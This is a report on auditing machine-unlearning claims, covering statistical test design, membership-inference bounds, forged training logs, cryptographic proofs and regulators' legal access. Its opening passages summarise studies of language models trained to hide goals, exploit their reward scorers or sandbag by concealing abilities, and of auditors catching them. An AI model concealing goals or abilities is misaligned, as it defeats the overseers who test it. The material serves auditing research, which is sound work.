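Auditors have already taken part in blind exercises of this kind, though the models concealed goals or abilities instead of deleted data. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that goal. Four teams with different levels of access then investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The exercise showed that an audit can work, but one model and four teams were too few to establish an error rate. It also included no model without a hidden goal, so it could not test whether teams would wrongly report one.

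Human teams can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from 2025, therefore gave the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The agents did best with tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data. Anthropic had also used this model to develop the agents, so their success rate on an unfamiliar model could be lower.

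The exercise closest to testing a removal claim is Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test, and the paper notes that superficial unlearning could cause it by accident. One team prepared five models, two that hid abilities and three that did not. Some of those three had odd but harmless behaviors, such as switching languages. The auditing team had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internals, then another 80 in which it could also train them.

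In the first phase, the auditors judged one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each innocent model was hiding something, and the only model they called fit for release was a hiding one. Training the models helped the auditors catch that hiding model, and they became less suspicious of one innocent model. But they also became less suspicious of the other hiding model, so they finished with two correct verdicts. Training on a single correct example fully restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved innocent models too, so the test was likely to fail some innocent models.

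Taylor and colleagues required innocent models to stay within five percentage points of their original performance because they had no reliable way to verify that a weaker model had actually lost an ability. Known-status sets for removal claims avoid this problem by using models that never had the knowledge. Taylor and colleagues also caution that several methods looked promising only after they knew the answers. An auditor's error rates should therefore come only from verdicts submitted before the auditor learns the answers.

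AuditBench is the largest of these sets. It has 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. Adding the best tool, a helper model that wrote many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

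These figures measure misses but not false accusations, since every model had a planted behaviour and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. They also measure the agent and its tools together. When the agent had the same text-continuation tool but not the helper, it left the tool unused in two-thirds of its attempts. An auditing firm's error rates should therefore be measured with the people, tools and time limits it uses in practice.

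### Do the error rates carry over to a frontier model?

A supervisor can prepare dozens of small models, but regulators will mostly care about the largest ones. Results for the Unlearning Depth Score are somewhat encouraging. Lee and colleagues applied it to models that had never seen half of the forget set, and so should have scored about 0.5. Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored 0.496, 0.482 and 0.455. For models that had never seen a tenth of the set, the score fell from 0.153 in the smallest to 0.101 in the largest. At each size, models that had missed more of the set scored higher, but a pass mark set on the smallest model could misclassify a larger one. The comparison of 20 tests used only the smallest size.

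An auditor's success can depend on how a model learned a behaviour, even when the model's size doesn't change. In AuditBench, the auditing agent's average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The two groups shared a base model and the same 14 behaviours, and differed only in how the researchers had planted and concealed those behaviours. Tools that read a model's internals helped the agent on the easiest group but reduced its success on models whose behaviours were more thoroughly concealed. A single average over these models would not predict the error rate on a new one.

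It isn't clear whether prepared models make the test too easy or too hard. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planting a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces. But Taylor and colleagues think that models trained to fool auditors may be harder to catch than models whose abilities are hidden by accident.

A test's failures on small models probably carry over to larger ones better than its successes do. The soft-token attack fails as a test because the soft tokens can store the answer, and larger models generally have longer vectors with more room for it. If a test wrongly fails a small model that was honestly retrained, there is no reason to trust it on a large one. Good results on small models only justify trying the test on larger ones.

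The auditor can run part of that trial inside the frontier model itself. In the test with 400 invented patients, the auditor can measure a method's false positive rate on the never-trained patients and its false negative rate on the kept patients. Neither group shows whether the method can find hidden knowledge. To test that, someone has to teach a copy of the frontier model new invented facts and then train it to hide them. If the developer won't release the weights, it would have to prepare the copy itself, and would then know which facts were hidden and how.

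## How many items are needed and what a pass proves

Suppose a developer says it has deleted several thousand facts from a model, and an auditor tests 100 of them chosen at random. Luck affects the result, because a model that has lost every fact will still guess some answers correctly, and one that has kept a few facts may not be asked about them. The auditor can calculate the size of both effects beforehand and use it to choose the number of questions.

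### Questions that a model can guess

If each question has four options, a model that knows nothing gets 25 of the 100 right on average. The chance that it gets exactly x right is

C(100, x) · a^x · (1 − a)^(100 − x)

where a is the chance of a right answer on each question, here 0.25. Adding up the chances for every score from 34 to 100 gives 2.8%. An auditor who fails any model that scores 34 or more will therefore wrongly fail a clean one 2.8% of the time.

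If the model has kept a share r of the facts and guesses the rest, a = r + (1 − r)/4. Keeping 20% of the facts raises a to 0.40, and the model fails the test 90.9% of the time. Keeping 5% raises a only to 0.2875, and the model fails 14.7% of the time. Detecting that model 90% of the time, with about the same false-fail rate, would take roughly 1,400 questions. Athena needed only 30 queries because its triggers almost always worked before deletion and rarely worked by chance.

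Very low scores suggest avoidance, and a guessing model scores 16 or less only 2.1% of the time. An auditor who fails models for very high or very low scores will wrongly fail 4.9% of clean ones.

Suppose the model scores 25. The auditor has no evidence that it kept any of the facts, but can still calculate how many it could have kept. A model that kept about 11% of them would have a true accuracy of about 33% and a 5% chance of scoring 25 or less, so the 95% upper limit on retention is about 11%. A score of 33 also passes, but its upper limit is 22%.

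"No evidence of retention" is a much weaker finding than "evidence that retention is below a stated level". A small test rarely detects retention, so the weaker finding is easy to get. A regulator who limits only the false-fail rate would therefore reward developers for choosing the smallest test available. A test needs roughly 1,200 four-option questions to give a clean model a 90% chance of showing that its retention is below 5%.

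### Facts that a model cannot guess

Postcodes and other unguessable facts are far more efficient. If the auditor recovers none of 100 such facts, the upper limit on retention is the value of r for which that result would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − r)^100 = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%

If the auditor recovers none of the facts, the upper limit on retention is roughly 3 divided by the number tested. The auditor needs to test 59 facts and recover none to show retention below 5%, and 299 to show it below 1%. Recovering a single fact refutes the claim that the developer removed everything, but if the auditor tested 100 facts, the upper limit rises only to 4.7%.

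The 95% means that if retention were above 2.95%, fewer than 5% of such tests would recover nothing. The calculation also assumes that the attack would recover any fact still in the model. If the attack recovers only half of those facts, the limit doubles to 5.9%. The auditor can measure the share it recovers on the kept patients and the known-status models described earlier.

The limit also depends on the facts being independent. Suppose the 100 facts come from ten documents, and unlearning removes either everything in a document or nothing. The auditor then has only ten independent trials, and recovering none of the facts gives an upper limit of 26% instead of 3%.

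When answers about the same patient are partly correlated, the effective number of independent questions is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number asked, m is the number about each patient and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same patient. For example, four questions about each of 140 deleted patients make 560 questions, but if ρ is 0.5, the effective number is only 224. Adding patients therefore helps more than adding questions about the same patients.

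### From membership inference to a lower bound on ε

The simplest membership inference attack classifies a record as a "member" of the training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, because models usually have lower loss on text they were trained on. The attack's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members it classifies as members, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it classifies as members.

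These rates can test the ε in the formal definition of unlearning. The auditor prepares many models that trained on Ilka Morrow's record and then unlearned it, along with many reference models that never saw it. The definition covers every possible set of weights, including the set for which the attack reports "member". It therefore requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, which rearranges to

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

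*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) derives a matching bound from the attack's "non-member" answers, and an auditor can use whichever is larger.

For example, suppose the attack reports "member" for 300 of 1,000 unlearned models and 50 of 1,000 reference models. With δ = 0, the formula gives ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.79. Both rates are estimates, so we use exact binomial limits at 97.5% confidence each. The TPR is then at least 27.17% and the FPR at most 6.54%, so ε is at least ln(0.2717/0.0654) = 1.42 with 95% confidence overall. With only 20 models of each kind and the same rates (6 and 1 "member" reports), the limits would be 11.89% and 24.87%, and the lower bound on ε would be zero.

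In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) used this method to refute a published guarantee of ε = 0.21 for a private training algorithm. They trained 100,000 small models on handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same digits plus one mislabelled image. Their attack classified 4,922 of the models trained with the extra image as "member", and 174 of those trained without it. Even after a very cautious allowance for sampling error, ε was above 2.79. The guarantee failed because a coding mistake made the protective noise added during training far too small. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a failed attack on that image would not have confirmed the guarantee.

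### Why a small lower bound proves little

This method, like the two-sample tests, needs many trained models. The batch-guessing audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues gets more information from each model. For unlearning methods without a valid guarantee, they used 4,500 single photographs, and the auditor guessed the status of 3,000 of them in each of ten runs.

The largest lower bound on ε was 142.5, for a method that adjusts the weights using the curvature of the loss. Its mathematical guarantee covers only convex models, and the audit detected its use on a non-convex network. Model clipping, whose guarantee covers such networks, had lower bounds near zero.

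Those near-zero results are much weaker evidence than the large ones. The lower bound stayed near zero even when Sarmasarkar and colleagues set the guaranteed ε to 100,000, which is practically no guarantee. In these tests the auditor had only six batches of 750 photographs to guess, because bigger batches made any leftover influence easier to detect. By the paper's formula, guessing all six correctly in each of the 100 runs would have given a lower bound of only about 3.2, so the audit could not have contradicted a guarantee of ε = 5, let alone 100,000.

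The lower bound also depends heavily on the data. The bound for gradient ascent was 79.5 on the photographs when the researchers chose the forget set at random, but 0.17 on text from Shakespeare's plays. A developer could therefore make a method look good by choosing which data to test it on. A large lower bound can refute a guarantee, but only a mathematical proof can set an upper limit on ε.

### Averages hide the most exposed records

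An average can look good while a few people remain badly exposed. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* with an attack called RULI. For each deleted record, RULI compares the unlearned model's response with responses from two sets of practice models, one that learned and then unlearned the record and one that never saw it. An ordinary attack pools the records and applies one rule to all of them.

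The researchers sorted photographs by how strongly a model had memorised them. The table shows the share of deleted photographs that RULI identified at a 1% false-positive rate. In the last two rows, the forget set included both more and less strongly memorised photographs.

| Photographs tested | Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | Scrub |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 7% | 3% |
| Least memorised | 0% | 0% |
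| Most memorised | 22.75% | 8.53% |

Scrub trains the model to move away from its original answers on the forget set while keeping its other answers. Scrub and gradient ascent looked almost equally good by average accuracy. On the mixed forget set, one differed from a retrained model by 7.75 percentage points and the other by 7.5. But RULI identified far more of the most memorised photographs after gradient ascent than after Scrub.

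These results come from single runs with at most a few hundred photographs of each kind, so a 1% false-positive rate means only a few errors. The exact figures are uncertain, but a third method showed a similar pattern.

The 2.95% upper limit can hide the same problem. If a developer claims to have deleted 10,000 records, the limit allows for up to 295 that are still intact, and these may be the most unusual people's records. An auditor should identify the most strongly memorised records before deletion and test them as a separate group, with enough records to calculate an upper limit for that group.

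Finding such records is harder in large language models. Naderloui and colleagues trained 60 practice models for their text experiments, which was feasible because the language models were small. RULI identified up to 54% of the deleted seven-token sequences at a 1% false-positive rate. The researchers warn that testing each record this way may be impractical for commercial models. An auditor can instead plant records in different numbers of copies. This takes less computation because the auditor knows in advance which records the model is likely to memorise most.

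### Scoring an audit as a game

Auditors who use different attacks or data can get membership inference results that are impossible to compare. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2025) addresses this by defining the audit as a game. The data is split at random into a retain set, a forget set and an equally large test set that is not used for training. The developer trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. An attacker receives the unlearned model and records from either the forget set or the test set, and has to say which set they came from.

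The attacker's advantage is the difference between how often it answers "test set" when that is right and how often it does so when that is wrong, averaged over all possible divisions of the data. The developer's score is

Q = 1 − the largest advantage that any efficient attacker can achieve

Full retraining always scores exactly 1. Some records may look like training data even when tested on a model that was not trained on them, but across all possible divisions each record is in the forget set as often as in the test set, so the effect cancels out. Trying every division is impossible, so Tu and colleagues use two, swapping the forget and test sets in the second. The swap preserves the cancellation, which two unrelated random divisions would not.

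They also connect the score to the formal guarantee. With δ = 0, an ε of 0.1 ensures a score of at least 0.90, but their formula ensures no minimum score once ε exceeds about 1.1.

The score depends on how strong the tested attacks are, because nobody can try every possible attacker. On a standard set of photographs, retraining scored 0.993 and the best approximate method scored 0.888. A model that had unlearned nothing still scored 0.587, which Tu and colleagues attribute partly to weak attacks. A developer who had done almost nothing might therefore report 0.6 and seem to have done more than half the job. Anyone who reports such a score should also give the scores for retraining and for no unlearning.

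### Many tests, repeated attempts and missing answers

The error rates above apply to a single test with a pass mark fixed in advance. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a clean model, each with a 2.8% false-fail rate, the chance that at least one fails is 43%. Reporting only the failures would make an honest developer look guilty.

Privacy auditors often make a version of this mistake by trying many thresholds for an attack and reporting whichever gives the highest lower bound on ε, according to *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026). In simulations where the true value was known, these bounds exceeded it up to 19.4% of the time, when they should have done so at most 5% of the time. Collecting more data made this worse. When Dorseuil and colleagues recalculated published audits with valid methods, the lower bounds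 that had relied on this practice fell by 5% to 93%, partly because the valid methods are cautious.

Fixing the threshold beforehand or choosing it on separate data avoids the problem, as it does for relearning settings. Another option is to divide the allowed error among the tests, as *Canaries in the Bank* does across five planted records and several bounds for each, but this makes each test weaker. If 20 tests share a 5% allowance, each gets 0.25%. With 100 four-option questions, the failing score then rises from 34 to 39, and a single test's chance of catching a model that kept 20% of the facts falls from 91% to 62%.

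Developers can also benefit from selection by running many tests and publishing only the passes, or by repeating one test until the model passes. A model that kept 20% of the facts has a 9.1% chance of passing the original test, but about a 38% chance of passing at least once in five attempts with new questions each time.

The auditor should publish every attempt. If the developer has not changed the model between attempts, the auditor should judge the answers from all attempts together. If the developer has changed it, the next attempt needs new facts, since the developer may have removed only those it saw in the first. The auditor should fix the maximum number of attempts and divide the allowed false-pass rate among them. With three attempts and a 5% allowance, each attempt may pass a model that exceeds the retention limit at most 1.7% of the time.

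Missing answers can change a result even more. Suppose a model refuses to answer 40 of 100 questions about unguessable facts and gets the other 60 wrong. Counting the refusals as successful deletions gives an upper limit on retention of 3%. Leaving them out gives 5%, but assumes that the model is no more likely to have retained those facts than the others. Counting them as retained gives 49%. The auditor should try to get answers by other means, such as reading token probabilities or relearning, and report the whole range if that fails.

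An attack can also skip records for which its evidence is weak. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a set of auditing tools, allows this because skipping can give a stronger lower bound on ε, but skipping too many records makes the estimate very uncertain. As with thresholds, the auditor has to fix the number of guesses in advance or correct for choosing it later.

Sometimes an audit is inconclusive. Suppose a regulator requires retention below 5% and the auditor recovers one of 50 unguessable facts. That one fact shows that the developer has not removed everything, but the upper limit on retention is 9.1%, so the auditor can't tell whether the model meets the requirement. The developer should not be given a pass for that result. It could ask for a larger test, with the number of extra facts and the final pass mark set before the auditor asks about any of the extra facts.

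## A verification protocol, step by step

Unlearning verification has no standard framework, as Xue and colleagues point out, but an auditor can assemble one from existing methods. The nine-step protocol below combines and orders these methods in a new way, and nobody appears to have run all nine steps together. The last column shows how far published work supports each step.

| Step | What the auditor does | Published support |
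|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Writes down what the developer removed, from which model, and who should be unable to recover it | Definitions exist, but the written form is new |
| 2. Pass levels | Fixes the pass mark before seeing any results | Standard statistics |
| 3. Planting | Plants records and confirms that the model learned them | Tested on classifiers and language models |
| 4. Requests | Sends deletion requests that look like real ones | Proposed for deletion, tested only in other fields such as forensics |
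| 5. Fixed version | Obtains one identified copy of the model and checks that customers use the same one | Tested on a very small model |
| 6. Testing | Questions the model, inspects it and trains it again | Each method tested separately |
| 7. Blind scoring | Keeps the testers from knowing which items should be gone | Used in audits of small models and in auditing games |
| 8. Error rates | Publishes how often the tests err on known-status models | Measured for some tests on small models |
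| 9. Retesting | Repeats the tests on later versions | New |

### A company that deletes patients' records

Consider a company that trains a language model on records from medical clinics and uses it to draft letters. It tells patients that it deletes their data on request. This statement is too vague to test, so the company and the auditor agree on a fuller one:

- Within 30 days of a request, the company removes every copy of the person's records from its training data.
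- Nobody who has the weights can then recover a detail that appeared only in those records, even with an agreed amount of further training.
- The model's accuracy on other patients' records falls by no more than five percentage points.

The auditor reuses the design with 400 invented patients, including Ilka Morrow, but adds a random nine-digit patient number to each record. These numbers are practically impossible to guess.

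The regulator requires that fewer than 5% of the numbers remain in the model. On known-status models built to hide such numbers, the auditor's tests recovered 90% of them. The auditor plans to request 140 deletions and will pass the company if the tests recover at most two of the numbers. A company that had left 5% of the numbers in its model would pass only 4.6% of the time. The auditor seals this rule along with the list of patients.

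Cooperating clinics then upload documents about 300 of the patients in the usual way. After training, the model can reproduce the numbers for 280 of them. The auditor picks 140 of these at random and, over six months, requests deletion of their data through all the routes real patients use, which are the web form, email and post.

When the company reports that it has finished unlearning, it gives the auditor a copy of the weights, and the auditor saves their hash. But the company could unlearn the records only in this copy and keep serving customers the old model. *Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) calls this forking. To check for it, the auditor sends the same few hundred prompts to the copy and to the public service, with random sampling switched off. A few answers may differ because the two run on different machines or because the service filters its output, but frequent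 differences need an explanation.

The testers ask the model about all 280 patients and the 100 never-trained ones in random order, without knowing which group each belongs to. Checking a nine-digit number takes no judgement, but testers must judge when to stop trying to recover it, and a tester who knew that a record should be gone might give up sooner or later than for other records. The testers also look for numbers that the model ranks as unusually likely or unlikely.

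For the relearning test, a supervisor splits the 140 deleted patients in half. One copy of the model trains on the first half and answers questions about the second, and another copy does the reverse, so the test covers every deleted patient.

Suppose questioning recovers six of the 140 numbers, relearning recovers 35 more, and neither recovers any from the patients whose records were never used in training. The company fails by a wide margin. The auditor then opens the list and finds that the six patients whose numbers questioning recovered had all made their requests by post, so perhaps nobody opened the letters. The other 35 requests did reach the unlearning method, which hid the numbers without removing them. A test on records the company had chosen itself would have missed the problem with the posted requests.

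The auditor publishes the result with the tests' error rates, then repeats the audit on later versions of the model. A new version could reintroduce the deleted records if, for example, the company restored an old backup of its training data. Further training on other patients' records could also bring back numbers that the unlearning method had only hidden.

### A laboratory that says its model lacks hazardous biology

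An AI laboratory says its model lacks the knowledge needed to make a pathogen more dangerous. Nobody planted anything before training, so the auditor cannot carry out steps 3 and 4. The other steps still apply, though some give weaker results.

Writing the claim is harder than before because, as Triantafillou and colleagues note, a partial set of examples does not uniquely define the concept behind it. The laboratory therefore cannot describe what it removed by handing over its forget set alone. Outside biologists need to list which subtopics the model should have lost and which neighbouring ones, such as vaccine design, it should have kept. The laboratory sees sample material for only some of the lost subtopics.

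| Missing | Replacement | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Planted facts | Questions on withheld subtopics | Certainty about how the model learned an answer |
| Proof that the model learned them | The same questions put to the version before unlearning | Little, if that version exists |
| Blind deletion requests | A copy of the model taken on an unannounced date | A test of how the laboratory handles routine requests |
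| Never-trained items | A smaller model trained on filtered data | A baseline from the same model |

If the laboratory filtered its training data instead of unlearning afterwards, there is no earlier version of its model to test. The auditor can put the questions to a similar model trained on unfiltered data. Correct answers would show that a model can learn them from such data, but not that the laboratory's model would have learned them without the filtering.

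The missing baseline matters most in the relearning test. Suppose that, after training on one set of facts (T), the original model scores 84% on a separate set (V) and the unlearned model scores 52%. If an untaught model would score 34% after the same training, the unlearned model has kept

(52 − 34) / (84 − 34) = 36%

of the original's advantage. Without an untaught model, the auditor knows only that the baseline is probably no lower than 25%, the score for guessing. The share kept is then at most (52 − 25) / (84 − 25), or 46%. It could also be zero, because an untaught model might reach 52% by combining the training with its general knowledge of biology.

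A smaller filtered model gives a rough baseline. But a small model may be worse at applying what it learns, which would make the baseline too low and overstate retention. A laboratory that narrowly fails the test could reasonably object to this baseline.

Because the questions are multiple-choice, the auditor needs about 1,200, or 150 on each of eight withheld subtopics, to show that retention is below 5%. This sample size applies only to testing what the model reveals when asked. After relearning, uncertainty in the baseline could easily be larger than a difference of a few points.

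The evidence would therefore support a narrower claim than the laboratory's. The auditor could report that the model scored no better than guessing on the withheld subtopics, and how far a given amount of retraining raised its score. For its next model, the laboratory could let the auditor plant an invented, harmless branch of biology in the training data.

### What the weights cannot prove

In both cases, a pass means the auditor tried to recover something and failed. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that the weights alone can never prove unlearning, because the same weights could arise with or without the disputed data.

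The argument starts from how neural networks learn. At each step, training takes a small group of examples, called a minibatch, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average:

new weights = old weights − η · (average gradient over the minibatch)

Here η is the learning rate, and the gradient is the direction of change that would most increase the model's error. The update depends only on the average gradient across the minibatch. Suppose Morrow's record and two others would shift a certain weight by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, an average of 0.4. Three other patients' records that would shift it by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 have the same average, so a minibatch of those three moves the weight to exactly the same value.

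A developer could replace every minibatch in its training log that contains Morrow's record with one that doesn't but has nearly the same effect. The new log would be a plausible record of training that reached the existing weights without her data. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The developer could then claim to have retrained the model even though it hasn't changed.

They tried it on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For a sample of training steps that had used a chosen image, they drew random minibatches without that image and kept the closest match. With 1,000 images in each minibatch, the resulting weights were about 10⁻⁶ away from the originals. When they limited the search to a sixtieth of the data, the distance was still below 10⁻⁴. An inspector has to tolerate some error, since the same computation gives slightly different results on different hardware.

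Forging takes little computation. If the model saw Morrow's record ten times and the developer tries 400 replacements each time, that makes 4,000 trial steps. But the experiment matched individual steps and didn't include a language model. Thudi and colleagues also accept that a stricter check might catch their particular attack, though they expect an arms race between forgers and inspectors.

Recovery tests are still useful because the argument concerns only what is possible, and an auditor can also consider what is likely. If the auditor can recover Morrow's nine-digit number from the weights, honest training without her record would almost never have produced those weights. A forged log can match them only because the developer chose the log's minibatches to fit weights it already had. Recovering the number therefore still refutes a removal claim, whatever the log contains.

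Thudi and colleagues are right, though, that clean-looking weights do not prove the developer removed anything. They conclude that the only claim a developer can support is that it ran a particular procedure, and that outsiders must be able to inspect that procedure.

Blind deletion requests test that procedure. If a company answered every request with a forged log and left its weights unchanged, the model would still output the planted numbers. Each test request can also reveal a lost letter or a missed copy. One model could pass through luck or special effort, but these are much less likely to explain passes across many requests that the company cannot distinguish from real ones.

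Requests processed in the same run test the unlearning method only once. If the company runs the method once a month, 140 requests over six months test the handling of requests 140 times but the method only six times. If each run either works or fails for all of that month's requests, six successes show with 95% confidence only that the method fails less than 39% of the time. The auditor would need years of monthly runs to put a tight limit on that failure rate.

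### Training records, cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

A training record can document the procedure directly. One version, called proof-of-learning, stores intermediate copies of the model along with the data and settings for each step, so an inspector can rerun parts of the training. Its designers wanted to stop thieves from claiming someone else's model. A thief who has only the final weights would struggle to invent a plausible history, but a developer has the true history and needs to alter only a few steps to fake unlearning. Thudi and colleagues therefore consider such records insufficient to prove unlearning.

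Cryptographic proofs are harder to fake. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) has the developer commit to its data and model by publishing hashes. The developer then proves that it trained the model on the committed data, that it correctly ran an agreed unlearning procedure, and that the deleted record is no longer in the training set. With each later update, it must also prove that it has not put the record back. An inspector can check the proofs without seeing the data.

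These proofs take a lot of computation. The table gives the times for models trained on 100 invented examples with ten numbers each, on a server with 256 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Time to prove training | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4 min 33 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Logistic regression | 5 min 8 s | 1 min 45 s |
| Neural network, 2 hidden units | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
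| Neural network, 4 hidden units | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

A language model has billions of weights and trains on billions of words. Eisenhofer and colleagues had not tried to optimise their proofs. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses newer proofs of training and is designed to resist forging. But *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) still lists proof size and the resulting delays as a key difficulty for large models.

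The proofs also don't cover duplicates of a record. Eisenhofer and colleagues give every record its own identifier, but a developer could add the same data again under a new one. They leave this problem to future work, since an honest user might happen to submit the same data. If two clinics had uploaded Morrow's record, a valid proof that the company had deleted one copy would not show that it had deleted the other.

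Secure hardware requires less computation but more trust. Weng and colleagues ran training inside an enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor that the machine's owner cannot secretly alter. The chip signs a statement of which code ran on which data. Their system first proves that the model was trained on the record, then that the company retrained the affected parts without it, and finally that new answers come from the retrained model, which prevents forking, where the company keeps answering from the old model.

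The widely used version of the enclave offered about 94 megabytes of memory, and a later one offered 188. Weng and colleagues tested a two-layer network on 56,073 shopping records, where their method added only about 3 megabytes of storage. For larger models, they suggest moving the work to graphics processors but say this is difficult to do securely. Their guarantee also assumes that the code has no bugs and that nobody has extracted the chip's secret keys.

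Even a perfect proof shows only that the developer ran the agreed procedure. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2024) points out that many approximate methods do not remove data completely even when the developer runs them faithfully. For example, proving that a company ran gradient ascent does not show that gradient ascent removed the data. Recovery tests therefore complement proofs, which can cover every real record in the dataset, by checking for what the procedure leaves behind.

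Only a reduced version of the protocol is practical for a large model today. The developer can publish hashes of its training data and of each model version. The auditor can then search the data for copies of Morrow's documents and rerun a few random training steps. These checks would catch careless mistakes and crude lies, but not a skilled forger.

### Who could run the protocol

Zhou and colleagues object that ordinary model services rarely allow checks that depend on signals planted before training or on detailed records of the process. This objection is more serious for some verifiers than for others.

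A regulator is in the strongest position because it can issue identity documents for invented patients, demand cooperation and publish a result that the company dislikes. However, it may lack the staff and computers to train large models. Thudi and colleagues suggest that a trusted regulator could bear the cost of verification for users, who could not afford it themselves.

An accredited laboratory could build up the technical skill to verify unlearning claims. Accreditation should depend on the laboratory's paperwork and on its results with models sent by an independent body, whose unlearning status is already known. Laboratories would also need to take blind tests.

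A contractor paid by the developer would probably get access soonest, because the developer chose to let it in. But it has a reason to please the developer, much as vendors of forensic proficiency tests face pressure to make the tests easier. It might stop after a weak attack or describe an inconclusive result as a pass. The developer could also withhold a failed result and hire someone else.

The safest arrangement divides the work between a regulator and a laboratory. The regulator plants the records, sends the deletion requests and keeps the list of which records should be gone. The laboratory tests the model without seeing that list. The developer pays a fixed fee to the regulator, which chooses the laboratory by lot so that neither the developer nor the laboratory can choose the other. The regulator publishes every result.

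### What access authorities can compel

Article 92 of the EU AI Act provides the power to examine large models. An implementing regulation, available on EUR-Lex, sets out how the European Commission evaluates general-purpose AI models and involves independent experts. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, and covers the technical means by which providers must grant access. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* describes an earlier draft that would have let the Commission obtain source code, model weights and infrastructure as well as API access.

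That access is enough for most of the biology case. It may even extend to models that a company uses only internally, as *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues. But these powers concern general-purpose models and are not a way to enforce one patient's deletion request.

That task falls to the data protection authorities, which can inspect AI systems and impose penalties, as Lin and colleagues note. Article 58 of the GDPR gives them access to all the personal data and information they need for their tasks, and to the equipment that processes the data, but it doesn't mention model weights. A company might argue that its weights contain no personal data, but an authority could reply that it needs the weights to check whether that is true.

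Neither power clearly covers planting records. An authority that demands weights after training can inspect and retrain the model, but can no longer add records to the original training data. Sending invented records to a company without its consent would probably need a separate legal basis.

The United States has no general power to compel such tests. An executive order signed by President Trump on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to design a framework for developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for 30 days before deployment. This access is voluntary, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed principles for AI legislation that included a federal role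 in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from a company it is investigating, but it has mostly gotten models deleted through settlements. A settlement could include the whole protocol. The company would agree to accept planted records in its next model and to hand over the weights for testing. The terms would also include the auditor's fee.

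### Handling weights and hazardous questions

The US order makes access to models subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection", as quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026). In an unlearning audit, these protections have to work in both directions, because the developer worries that the auditor will leak its weights and the auditor worries that the developer will read its questions.

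The developer and auditor can run the tests on offline computers at the developer's site, in a locked room that neither can open alone. Both inspect the machines beforehand. The developer then loads the weights, and the auditor loads the questions. They take only the scores out of the room, after both have checked the file. At the end, they wipe the machines together.

Tests involving hazardous biology need further precautions, because a successful relearning test produces a model more dangerous than the one the laboratory submitted. The auditor should destroy each retrained copy immediately after recording its scores. It should retrain only on public text that is close to the hazardous subject but contains no working instructions. Multiple-choice questions let the auditor measure the model's knowledge without having it write anything harmful.

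The published report can give scores by broad subject and leave out the questions, provided that outside experts have checked them against the claim.

### What it would cost

Nobody has published the cost of a complete audit of this kind, but the training runs in the relearning test can be counted. The patient case takes 24 runs, which cover six learning rates, two halves of the deleted records and two models (the original and the unlearned one). The biology case adds an untaught model, which brings the total to 36. Each run uses only a few hundred facts, so it needs far less computation than training the model did. If nobody has already trained an untaught model, training one may take much more computation than these runs.

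Staff would probably be the larger expense. They would have to write thousands of believable documents, recruit clinics and answer the company's emails on behalf of invented patients. Houston's forensic programme needs at least two full-time staff, even though its samples do not have to stay believable for months. Regulators could share resources such as the known-status models and the software for relearning tests, but they should not share planted records that a developer might recognise.

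In the model by Lin and colleagues, a regulator can sometimes do with fewer inspections when people request more deletions. Stricter unlearning then damages accuracy more, so a company is tempted to unlearn less thoroughly, which makes its failures easier to detect. This depends on the company behaving as the model predicts. A company that neglects one request in ten for lack of staff would not become easier to catch in this way.

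### After a failure

Lin and colleagues assume that a regulator runs several independent tests and finds the company non-compliant if it fails any of them. The company then pays a fine and has to unlearn the data properly. This rule suits tests that use unguessable patient numbers, but it would be unfair with multiple-choice tests, which a clean model can fail by chance.

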